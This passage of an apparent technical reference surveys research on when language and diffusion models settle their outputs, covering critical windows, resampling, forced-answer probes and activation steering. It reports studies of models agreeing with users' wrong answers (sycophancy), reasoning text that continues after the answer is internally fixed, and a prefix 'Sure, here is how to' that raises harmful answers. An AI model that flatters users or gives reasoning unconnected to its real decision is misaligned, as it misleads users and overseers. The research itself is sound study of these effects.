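For ‖μ‖ = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 5.99 and 1.63. At a noise time of 5.99, the centres are only 0.05 from the midpoint, far too little to notice against a spread of 1. By 1.63, they are 3.9 away and the clouds hardly overlap. The formulas leave a safety margin. This reference's own exact calculation of the total variation distance for two such clouds gives a narrower window, from 4.37 down to 2.05.

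These formulas don't depend on the number of dimensions, so the window is the same for a small picture as for a large one if the clusters are the same distance apart. A greater distance moves the window to higher noise, which comes earlier in generation, but doesn't make it longer. The number of denoising passes within the window depends on the noise schedule. If a model makes 20 of its 50 passes between noise times 4.37 and 2.05, the dog's position will take 20 passes to settle.

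Masked text can settle faster. Suppose a model can write only two texts, which differ at 50 positions. A single visible token at any of these positions reveals which text it is. Under the formulas with ε = 0.1, the window runs from 99.8% to 91.2% masked, so the choice is settled within the first tenth of generation. If the texts differed at only ten positions, the window would stay open until about 63% of the tokens were still masked.

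### The same moment in physics

Before the general theorem existed, physicists described this kind of transition in diffusion models as symmetry breaking. They imagine a landscape whose valleys are where noisy pictures are most common. At high noise, the two clusters of dog pictures share one valley, which is lowest halfway between them. As the noise decreases, that low point rises into a ridge with a valley on either side, and a picture near the top must end up in one or the other. In the example, the valley splits when each cluster's centre is one spread from the midpoint, at a noise time of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which is inside the window by either calculation.

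Li and Chen recount three such studies. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analysed when the midpoint becomes unstable and solved the case of data with only two possible values. Biroli and colleagues (2024) calculated when generation commits to one of two Gaussian clusters, which they called speciation. Sclocchi and colleagues (2024) used artificial data with a grammar of several levels and predicted the window accurately, though without a rigorous proof. Li and Chen also proved bounds for mixtures of clusters that each have a single, well-defined peak, but their proof relied on mathematics specific to Gaussian noise, and its error grew with the number of dimensions. The 2025 theorem removed both limitations, so it also applies to language models.

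### Problem solving as a random walk

In a text, the evidence can build up much more slowly. Li and colleagues illustrate this by modelling the solution of a maths problem as a walk along a line, where each step of reasoning goes one place forwards or backwards. Reaching +A means a correct answer, and reaching −A means a wrong one. The model works in either a strong mode, where each step goes forwards with probability 0.5 + Δ, or a weak mode, where that probability is 0.5 − Δ. The early steps look much the same in both modes.

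For the strong mode, the number of steps after which the mode is settled is

n = ln(2/ε²) / (2Δ²)

With Δ = 0.1, steps go forwards 60% of the time in the strong mode and 40% in the weak one. For ε = 0.01, n is about 495. The formula comes from asking how reliably one could guess the mode from whether most steps so far went forwards. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the chance of a wrong guess by exp(−2nΔ²), which is 1 in 20,000 after 495 steps. The total variation distance between the two modes is then at least 0.9999, as the theorem requires. The total length of the text does not appear in the formula, so the mode is settled after 495 steps whether the text has 1,000 steps or 100,000. (A has to be greater than 495, so that the walk can't end earlier. The paper's formula for the start of the window gives a negative number of steps at these values, so it is no help here.)

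The 495 steps are a cautious upper limit. Each forward step multiplies the odds in favour of the strong mode by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each backward step divides them by the same number, so a lead of 12 forward steps gives odds of about 130 to 1. A walk in the strong mode gains 0.2 places per step on average, so it typically has such a lead after about 60 steps.

Whether a feature settles within a few steps depends on how strongly each step reveals it. If Δ is only 0.05, the limit rises to almost 2,000 steps. But two kinds of text may also be identical up to some point and then diverge within a few tokens. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its opening words. When Li and colleagues began Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests with more and more of the phrase "Sure, here is how to", the probability of a harmful answer jumped after only a few tokens.

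Examples in a prompt can also produce a sharp change. Suppose each example lists 10,000 random numbers and a total, which is the sum of the numbers at the same 20 positions each time, plus some noise. In large problems of this type, even a perfect statistician can't tell whether the totals follow such a rule or are random when the number of examples is slightly below a threshold, but can be almost certain when it is slightly above. Statisticians call this the all-or-nothing phenomenon, and Li and colleagues prove that it is a critical window. If the noise has a variance of 1, the threshold is about 82 examples by the formula they cite.

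### Why coarse features usually come first

One output can go through several critical windows. An image may first be settled as showing an animal, then a dog, then a spaniel. These categories form a tree in which each branch splits into smaller ones, and each split has its own window.

In image diffusion, noise shrinks all distances by the same factor, so at a high noise level only the largest differences between pictures remain visible. Generation reverses this process, so the largest differences appear first. Li and Chen proved this for Gaussian clusters nested inside larger clusters. In the two-cluster formulas, increasing the distance tenfold moves the window earlier by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units of noise time. That is almost exactly the length of the narrower window calculated above, so the windows of two features should overlap, rather than follow one another, unless their distances differ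 at least tenfold.

Here, a feature is "coarse" if changing it moves the output a long way in the space where the model works. Such a feature need not matter much to a viewer. Background colour affects nearly every pixel, so it may settle before a small object that gives the picture its meaning.

In a language model, features settle in the order they appear in the text. If the hotel review opens with "Room 412", the room number is settled long before the verdict, although the verdict is the coarser feature. For masked text, Li and colleagues show that features can be made to settle in any order by choosing the order in which the erasing process masks their positions. The features then settle in the reverse of that order.

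For the same reason, a model need not settle features in the order a person would. A guest may decide on a one-star rating before writing the first word, while a model trained on such reviews may not settle the rating until the last line. Li and colleagues prove that if the model and the process behind the data use the same kind of erasing, and their groups nearly match, then their trees nearly match too.

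The number of levels can also differ between model types. In the Gaussian examples, the number of successive windows stays constant or grows very slowly with the number of dimensions. In text, it can grow in proportion to length, because each new token may settle a feature. Li and colleagues speculate that autoregressive models might therefore be able to learn more complex hierarchies than diffusion models.

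### Critical windows in three language models

To test the theory, Li and colleagues first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five sentences to complete, each with a choice of two words, such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship". They cut the answers at different points, regenerated the rest and counted how often the model made the same choice again, using 10,000 generations. The probability of the same choice jumped exactly where the theory predicted, at the token that distinguishes one option from the other. This confirms that the method works, but the result could hardly have been different, since the model can't write "Pirate" after starting the word with an N.

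The second experiment used ordinary reasoning. The same Llama model, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5, all fairly small models of similar size from 2024, answered 400 questions from each of seven maths and reasoning benchmarks. Li and colleagues cut each solution at several points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each one. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one point to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, such windows occurred in 42.2% of Llama's solutions, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen's. The other solutions had no window by this definition, either because the answer was likely from the start or because it settled more gradually.

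Solutions with a critical window were less accurate in every combination of model and benchmark. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| ARC Easy | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| LogiQA | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| MMLU | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA | 44 | 42 | 55 |

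Wrong solutions also contained critical windows more often than right ones, by 1 to 33 percentage points. In one example, Phi-3 had to find the first term of an arithmetic sequence in which the first term equals the third minus the second and the fourth term is 8. The model wrote the third term as the second plus twice the common difference, instead of adding the difference once. The rest of the solution follows correctly from this mistake and arrives at 16/5 instead of 2. Li and colleagues locate the solution's critical window where it first states the key formula.

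The association between critical windows and wrong answers follows partly from how the windows are defined, so it doesn't show that the windows cause errors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. A correct solution starts with a 0.9 probability of reaching its own answer, so that probability can't rise by more than 0.5 unless it drops first. A wrong solution starts at 0.1 or less and has to rise to 1, which leaves room for a large jump. Wrong solutions would then have more critical windows even if their reasoning were no more abrupt. Comparing right and wrong solutions that started with the same probability would remove this effect.

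The experiment also can't show how many tokens the windows span. A jump between two cutting points means that the answer settled somewhere between them, and in a long solution those points may be many tokens apart.

### What it costs to change a settled outcome

The theorem and these reasoning experiments describe only q, the probability of an outcome without steering, and not V, the highest probability that steering can achieve. Steering may still be able to produce an outcome that has become very unlikely without it.

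Steering can reverse a settled outcome if the text has enough steps left, as the random walk shows. After 495 steps in the weak mode, the walk is at about −99, and the model will almost certainly continue in that mode. Suppose that steering then makes 60% of the following steps go forwards. About 495 steps later the walk is back at zero, and after another 60 it has a lead of 12. The steering can then stop, because the odds are 130 to 1 that the model will continue in the strong mode.

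How much does a change like this require? The following derivation is this reference's own and uses only standard information theory. Let P be the distribution of finished outputs from the current state without steering, and Q the distribution with steering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

Its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Suppose steering raises the probability of the target outcome from a to b. If we now record only whether each output has the target feature and discard everything else, we are processing the outputs, and the data processing inequality holds for KL divergence as well. The divergence between the full distributions must therefore be at least as large as that between the two yes-or-no results:

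KL(Q‖P) ≥ b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

The right-hand side is called the binary KL divergence. This bound is the best possible because it holds with equality when a change makes target outputs more common and all others less common but keeps the proportions within each group the same.

For scale, the last column of the table converts each value in nats into the probability of a single token. Forcing the model to write a token that had probability p takes ln(1/p) nats.

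| Probability without steering | Minimum cost of reaching 0.9 | Same as forcing one token with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 nats | 69% |
| 0.1 | 1.76 nats | 17% |
| 0.01 | 3.8 nats | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 5.9 nats | 0.3% |

After a critical window, redirecting a model's output takes a larger change on average. Suppose every review starts with a 0.5 chance of being negative, and after the window half of them have a chance of 0.99 and half a chance of 0.01. Before the window, raising the chance to 0.9 takes at least 0.37 nats for each review. Afterwards it takes none for the half already at 0.99 and at least 3.8 nats for the rest, an average of 1.9, or about five times as much. Even 3.8 nats is not a large change for a text. If the model gives the word "but" a probability of 2% after a run of praise, and a negative verdict usually follows that word, forcing it may be enough.

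The required divergence matters more when few steps remain. A text's total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If fluency allows at most 0.1 nats per token, raising the probability to 0.9 takes at least 4 tokens from a starting point of 0.5, but at least 39 from 0.01. Either change could be possible with 50 tokens of the hotel review left, but only the first could be with 20 left.

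These figures limit how much the distribution of outputs changes, not how long the steering vector is. A short vector may change the output a lot if the later layers are sensitive to its direction, while a long one may have almost no effect. A large divergence doesn't guarantee success, since steering can make the text incoherent without making it negative. In flow matching, where a is 0 for every position of the dog but one, the divergence is infinite if the dog moves, even if a small push is enough to move it.

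## When does a language model settle on its answer?

The theory of critical windows concerns qₖ, the probability of an outcome if nobody intervenes after step k. In text, researchers can estimate qₖ directly by regenerating the rest of an answer from many points. They have also used substitutes that require less computation, such as asking the model for its answer early, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or reading the answer from the model's activations. Several of these studies found that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing, but a study of addition found that the answer becomes stable only near the end. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

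### Regenerating from every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced the practice of regenerating a text from every token. They start from one finished answer, the base path. At each position t they list the tokens that had a reasonable chance of appearing there. They put each of these in turn after the unchanged beginning and let the model complete the text several times. A second model then extracts the final answer from every completion. This gives a distribution of final answers oₜ,w for each possible token w. Averaging over the tokens gives the distribution before the model has chosen one:

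oₜ = Σ_w p(w | tokens before t) · oₜ,w

This is the martingale property of qₖ again. At a forking token, the possible tokens lead to sharply different distributions over answers, so the choice of one token changes the likely answer.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found many forking tokens. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34, when nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks occur where one would expect them. For example, whether a model writes that the current year is 2021 or 2024 will probably determine whether it names Queen Elizabeth or King Charles as the British head of state. But others occurred at punctuation marks or at the choice between "that" and "who".

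Abrupt changes can be detected automatically by plotting how far oₜ has moved from its starting value and fitting straight segments to the curve. A change counts if a curve with at least one break is more than nine times as probable as one without. A separate analysis looks for alternatives to the base path that would have changed the outcome. Such alternatives can matter even when each is unlikely. If the model has a 1% chance of taking one at each of 100 tokens, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. In that case, the answer settles gradually, without a clear break.

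### Where agreement with the user begins

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used resampling to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered school science questions that they usually got right on their own. In the study, each question came at the end of a conversation in which the user had expressed uncertainty or a personal stake, and the user suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence of a model's reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 completions from the text before it and 20 from the text up to and including it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

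In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation occur where tectonic plates meet. The model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until the fifth sentence of its reply, which mentioned the village. In that sentence, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it.

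Duszenko examined one model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, in more detail. Its sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning. Of the reasoning traces that ended in agreement with the user, 87% contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of those that ended in the correct answer. Part of this gap probably reflects the model's chance of answering correctly at the start of each trace, as with the critical windows in wrong maths solutions. The model resisted the suggestion in 408 of 509 conversations, so this chance was usually high at first and had more room to fall than to rise.

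The model's answer could still change after an anchor. Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the 509 traces, an average of almost three per trace. Accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice in a trace unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have turned back towards the correct answer after an anchor.

Duszenko also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to recognise sycophantic anchors. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across the four models, the probes were right 55–68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 73–78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The resampling supports this more directly, because the correct answer's probability can fall by 50 points only if it was still at least 50% just before the anchor.

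### Stopping the reasoning and forcing an answer

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and Duszenko needed more than 200,000 completions. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forced answer completion, which takes less. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends it, and added an opening such as "The answer is", so that the model had to answer at once. This shows how the answer changes during the reasoning, and the answer is considered stable from its last change onward.

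The forced answer often changes for a sentence or two and then changes back, so Datta and colleagues also smoothed the sequence of answers by accepting a new one only after it had persisted for several sentences. The table gives the smoothed results for Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters.

| Task | Answer changes at least once | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
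| Multiple choice | 33% | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 77% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 856 |

Across all tasks, the model changed its answer in 32% of queries, though this rate varied widely by task. The model nearly always had its choice of tool from the start, but it usually changed its numeric answers. It wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. On three harder benchmarks, 32–67% of the reasoning came after the last change.

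A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if it had to stop now, whereas qₖ describes the answer it will reach if it continues. Suppose a model is adding two long numbers in writing and almost never makes a mistake. The probability that it will reach the correct sum is close to 1 from the first token, but if we interrupt it after the units column, it may give a wrong number. The forced answer may also stay the same for ten sentences even though new continuations along the way would often lead to a different one.

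### Comparing the probabilities of yes and no

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, don't sample an answer at all. For yes-or-no questions, they compute how probable it is that the model would continue with a phrase meaning yes or one meaning no, and take the difference of the logarithms:

δ = ln P(yes phrases) − ln P(no phrases)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The commitment time is the first token at which the leading answer has a margin of at least 2, matches the model's eventual answer, and keeps its lead until the answer appears. The lead time is the number of tokens from that token until a program can read the answer in the text.

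They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so resampling would produce the same text every time. In the terms used for flow matching, qₖ is 0 or 1 from the start. δ can still change from token to token, because it measures the model's preference rather than the decoded text.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in short templates, most of which asked whether the sum of four numbers was even. On three versions of this parity task, the average lead was 17 to 20 tokens, in texts where the answer appeared after about 41 to 54 tokens. The average lead was 31 tokens when the task was to compare two sums. A few long leads raised the parity averages, and the median leads were only 9 or 10 tokens. In a rerun with stricter templates, the average leads were between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for parity and 13.7 for the comparison.

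These shorter leads may reflect the template more than hidden knowledge. In the original parity template, the line before the verdict states whether the total is even or odd. A person could work out the answer from that line before the program registers it, so part of the lead is the time the model needs to write the next label.

δ follows the model's own answer and not the truth. In the comparison task, eight wrong answers also became stable before they appeared, by an average of 19 tokens.

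### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

The answer may also be readable before the model has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social norms and sports. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt and computed the difference between the mean for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the mean for those it went on to answer "no". They measured how well this direction separated new questions using AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

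The AUC was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social norms for every model, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logic, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing on that task.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at each reasoning step whether the correct answer had an internal probability above 0.3 and whether the text had stated it yet. They measured the internal probability with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to activations from earlier layers to show which tokens these already make likely. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches the team classified, the internal signal had stopped changing while the text went on. Replacing the text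 of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Why addition appears to settle late

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, made models answer at successive points in their reasoning on four- and six-digit additions. The models were three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and each continued from reasoning that it or another stage had written. A run counted as committed from the first point after which every forced answer was correct. Across all pairings of the stage that wrote the reasoning and the stage that continued it, at most 19% of runs had committed halfway through the reasoning, at most 44% had committed 80% of the way through, and between 40% and 84% had committed by the end.

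Accuracy fell and then recovered as the models were given more of the written reasoning. In a related test with 100 shorter additions, models from two of the training stages gave the correct sum 98–99% of the time without any reasoning. They were right only 17–22% of the time when Dalton supplied the first two-thirds of a written solution, and 89–96% of the time with the complete reasoning. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models had lost the answer, because, as Dalton notes, interrupting a calculation can elicit a partial result.

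Resampling, unlike forcing an early answer, would show that most of these additions were likely to end correctly throughout. The two stages finished 90 and 97 of their own 100 solutions correctly. Since the average of qₖ doesn't change from step to step, the average probability of ending with the correct sum was also about 0.90 and 0.97 two-thirds of the way through, when only about a fifth of forced answers were right. (This comparison is this reference's inference from Dalton's figures.)

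Dalton's definition is also stricter than the others. A model that settles on a wrong answer never counts as committed, whereas Datta and Zhang and their colleagues compare each answer with the model's own final one. A single slip also delays the commitment time. Suppose a model has its answer throughout but gives a wrong number 10% of the time when interrupted. With ten checks left, the run has only a 35% chance of counting as committed at that point. Smoothing removes many such slips.

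The choice of task explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, while a multi-digit sum is correct only if every digit is, and the written solution contains many other numbers that a model answering early might repeat. Datta and colleagues also found that most answers changed on numeric problems, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest.

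The evidence that training matters is weaker. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the answer was much harder to read before the reasoning on every task except anachronisms. They suggest that such models determine more of their answers while reasoning. But this result comes from one model, and all three of Dalton's training stages showed the U-shape. Li and colleagues compared nine models, including three Qwen models and versions of them trained on a reasoning model's outputs. The internal signal and the text agreed at similar rates in the original and trained versions. The training lowered the rate slightly at 7 billion parameters, raised it at 14 billion and lowered it at 32 billion. These changes were much smaller than the differences between benchmarks.

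### A formed answer can still change

Cox and colleagues tested whether reasoning can still change an answer that a model has before it starts reasoning. They used 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. First they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. Then they had another model, GPT-5, make small edits to the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives averages over the five models.

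| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answer changes without reasoning | Answer changes after wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 7% | 68% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 24% | 36% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 6% | 32% |

On anachronisms, the models almost always had the answer before reasoning and rarely needed the reasoning to give it, yet they changed it in two-thirds of cases when the reasoning pointed the other way. On social norms, the answer was just as easy to read beforehand but much harder to overturn. A probe can therefore show that an answer has formed, but not how easily contrary reasoning can change it. Cox and colleagues call such answers "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can defeat them.

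Dalton's additions show the same thing. On ten problems, both training stages gave the correct sum without reasoning, but one of them had also written a solution that led to a wrong sum. When Dalton gave both stages this solution, cut off just before the final answer, the stage that had written it gave the wrong sum all ten times. The other gave the wrong sum seven times and the correct sum three times.

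Removing the reasoning tests commitment, or whether the model already has its answer, while replacing it with wrong reasoning tests controllability, or whether an intervention can still change that answer. Replacing a whole line of reasoning is a large intervention, however, so these results do not show that a limited change to the activations would also work.

Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding their probe direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed the answer, more often than random directions of the same length did. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the steering had almost no effect beyond that of random directions. In some cases the model invented facts to fit the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it stated the correct facts and drew the opposite conclusion. Because the steering also acted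 on the tokens of the answer itself, the experiment can't show whether steering only the earlier tokens would have been enough.

Zhang and colleagues also steered their model along a direction that predicts δ. At the highest strength, 68% of the measured values moved the intended way, but by only 0.12 on average, while the typical distance to the other answer was 2.6. None of the written answers changed. These pushes were too weak to show whether stronger ones could still have changed the answers.

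### Why a stabilization time is not a live alarm

It would be useful to know, while a model is writing, that it has just settled on its answer. We can't use the stabilization times above for this, because we know which change of answer was the last only once the text is complete.

The last change in a forced answer can be a misleading sign of when the model settled. Suppose the answer has a 2% chance of switching at each of 50 sentences. It never switches in 36% of texts, and in the others an average of about 20 sentences follow the last switch. The chance of switching stays at 2% even after the last switch, and after the first 20 sentences there is still a 45% chance of a switch in the remaining 30. In hindsight, though, the model seems to have decided early and then explained itself at length.

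Zhang and colleagues tested a stopping rule on their templates during generation. It stopped as soon as δ had a margin of at least 2 and the same answer had led at the last three tokens, or at all tokens so far if there were fewer than three. On the parity tasks, the rule usually stopped within the first token or so, and the leading answer at that point matched the model's final answer only 51–52% of the time, no better than guessing. On the comparison task, where the preference changed less often, the two matched 95% of the time.

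Rules adjusted to each template using other examples did much better, with 89–100% correct in the stricter rerun. Three of the four rules waited until the text was at least 65% complete. Waiting for that point is possible when every text has nearly the same length, but harder for a hotel review that could end after 100 or 300 tokens.

Datta and colleagues instead trained a probe on the activations after each sentence to predict whether the answer the model would give if forced to answer at that point would match its final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe's confidence was high enough saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. A probe can therefore predict during generation whether the model has settled on its answer, but the prediction can be wrong, and its error rate has to be measured on the kind of text where it will be used.

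Even a perfect forecast of this type would show only whether the model will change its answer by itself. To find out whether steering could still change the answer, researchers have to steer the model at different points in the text.

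## Is a push at the start of a text enough?

The simplest way to steer a text is to push only at the beginning. If this works, later tokens need no steering, although steering them might still have an effect. Zhu and Zhu tested such short pushes, which they call Prefix Steering. They steered for one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, and compared the results with full steering, which continues to the end of the text.

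A push with a span of one token acts only on the last prompt token. It can still affect the generated text, because the first new token's probabilities depend on that position and later tokens depend on its cached values. A span of five also covers the first four generated tokens.

### One token against the whole text

The experiments cover two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks are refusing harmful requests, responding positively to negative sentences, and responding politely to impolite ones. The steering direction is the difference in mean activation between 100 examples with the property and 100 without it, and a strength of 1 means a push about as long as a typical activation. For each span, Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and chose the one that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples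 while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Steering only one or five tokens often gave much of the control of full steering while preserving more of the exam accuracy. On OLMo 3 7B, steering a longer span increased control slightly but reduced accuracy further. Stronger steering partly made up for a shorter span, but under full steering it improved safety little and reduced accuracy a lot. The general pattern also held for COAST, a method that rotates the activation towards the steering direction without changing its magnitude.

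A brief push does less damage, as expected, because it leaves nearly all of an exam answer unsteered. It also keeps much of its control over the output, which is more informative. In one example, a model steered only at the last prompt token began its answer to a question about making a synthetic opioid with "Sorry" and continued refusing without further steering.

Full steering still gave stronger control in some cases. It may also have been at a disadvantage, because the strengths tested were tenfold apart and its best setting could lie between two of them. The judge, another language model, gave each response a single label, so a response that started out positive and became less so towards the end could still count as positive.

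Since all these spans have the same onset, they show only that further steering often adds little once the first push has happened.

### A format that appears only after the reasoning

The other two tasks test whether an early push can last through a long answer. The models solved maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and had to end with a line beginning "The answer is". One task required the answer in plain text, and the other required it inside a LaTeX box, a common way to mark final answers. Responses could run to 4,096 tokens, and only the last line counted towards control. To find the direction, Zhu and Zhu gave each model the same 50 problems with and without the format instruction, and took the difference in means at the last prompt token.

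Short pushes often gave much of the control over this last line that full steering did, even though the model wrote the reasoning in between with little or no steering. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt also worked well. For plain answers, steering gave stronger control than asking, perhaps because the models tend to box mathematical answers by default. Prompts also worked well for sentiment and politeness, while steering was stronger on safety.

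The format tasks are better evidence of a lasting effect than refusals, because the first word of a refusal nearly determines the outcome. A push at the start can evidently make a feature more likely even if it appears only at the end.

### Weakening the push instead of stopping it

Steering can also weaken gradually. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared short spans of steering with a linear decrease to zero, an exponential decrease and two rules that adjust the strength at every token. These schedules gave more control on several tasks, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy over the short spans. Steering one token generally preserved more accuracy than steering five, which gave more control.

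The exponential schedule is much closer to full steering than to a single push. Its strength is proportional to exp(−t/128), so it halves every 89 tokens. Over 512 tokens, the pushes add up to about 126 times the first one.

One of the adaptive rules comes from Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), who had already reported that steering is concentrated early in a text. At each token, their rule compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a trial push. It sets the steering strength equal to the KL divergence between the two, up to a maximum. The strengths were largest early on, so the trial push changed the probabilities less later in the text.

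The divergence could shrink because steering loses power as the text grows, and Wehner and colleagues list long texts among the areas where steering methods need to improve. But it also shrinks when steering has already succeeded. Once a hotel review has begun "We were disappointed from the start", the model is likely to write complaints with or without a push, so pushing further changes little. Prefix Steering supports this second explanation, since much of the effect often remains after steering stops. Only a first push late in an unsteered text can show whether steering also loses power.

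### How one token can replace an instruction

Zhu and Zhu explain how changing one token could have the same effect as adding an instruction to the prompt. Their argument concerns a single attention head, one of several units in each layer that carry out attention with their own queries, keys and values. With aⱼ as the weight of position j, the head's output is

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

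Here q is the query of the current token, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and d is the number of dimensions of the query.

Suppose the last token of the prompt has a weight of 1 and all the other tokens together have a weight of 6. We now add an instruction consisting of one token with a weight of 3. The output becomes

(6v_others + v_last + 3v_new) / 10

Steering can produce the same output without the instruction if the last token contributes what it and the instruction contributed together. Its weight must rise from 1 to 4, and its value must become (v_last + 3v_new)/4. Because the weights are exponentials, quadrupling one means raising the score q·k/√d by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Zhu and Zhu prove that adding a single vector to the token's activation can make both changes, provided that some direction in activation space changes the token's score but not its value.

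This match is exact for one query, but later tokens have different queries. It stays exact if the query changes in a way that leaves two particular score differences the same, so a query with 128 dimensions can vary freely in at least 126 of them. A longer instruction adds more conditions. With 20 instruction tokens and one steered token, the proof guarantees only 107 free dimensions. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the matching ones. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B were consistent with this, and errors tended to be larger when the instruction or the steering covered more tokens.

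Mishra and colleagues found that steering produces activations no prompt can produce. The proof is consistent with this, because different activations can give the same output at one head. However, the proof holds the rest of the model fixed. In practice, a push at one layer changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above, and a vector that matches one head may not match the others. The experiments also used ordinary differences in means, which point only partly in the same direction as the vectors constructed in the proof. The proof therefore makes a lasting effect from one token plausible, but does not predict its size.

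### Trading span for strength

A related calculation shows how much stronger a push has to be if it covers fewer tokens. Suppose full steering adds λr to every position in a set S, and we want the same effect from adding βr at a single position j. As long as the attention weights stay the same, each steered position contributes its push multiplied by its share of the attention. The two versions then match when

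β* = λ · (Σ aᵢ over all positions i in S) / aⱼ

If two steered positions receive 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention and λ = 1, steering both contributes 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. A push at the first position alone needs a strength of 4 to contribute the same amount, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. A push at the second position alone needs a strength of 4/3. If ten positions receive equal attention, a push at one of them has to be ten times as strong to match steering all ten.

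The exchange rate also depends on which token is attending. If the next token divides its attention equally between the two positions, the push at the first position should have a strength of 2, not 4. In general, no single strength gives an exact match for all later tokens.

A push usually changes the attention weights too, which the formula ignores. Part of the bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the push's strength. Replacing 100 equally weighted pushes with one multiplies the strength by 100 and its square by 10,000, so the guarantee gets weaker as a single push replaces more of them.

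On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared one steered position with 128 positions steered at a strength of 0.1. Of the single strengths they tested, β* reproduced the attention outputs most closely on average. It may not be the best strength for controlling a text, because a push that reproduces full steering may also reproduce its damage to accuracy. They therefore chose the strengths for the main experiments by measuring control and accuracy directly.

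### Moving a single push to later steps

Prefix Steering varies how long the push lasts but always starts it at the same point. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead applied a push for exactly one step and moved it later in the text. They wanted to make a model reason step by step even though its prompt asked for the answer without explanation.

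They looked for sparse autoencoder features whose strength at the first step differed most between prompts that asked for reasoning and prompts that asked for a direct answer. They then kept the features that improved the model's answers when raised. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with the push applied only at the first step.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with one push | Prompt asks for reasoning |
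|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
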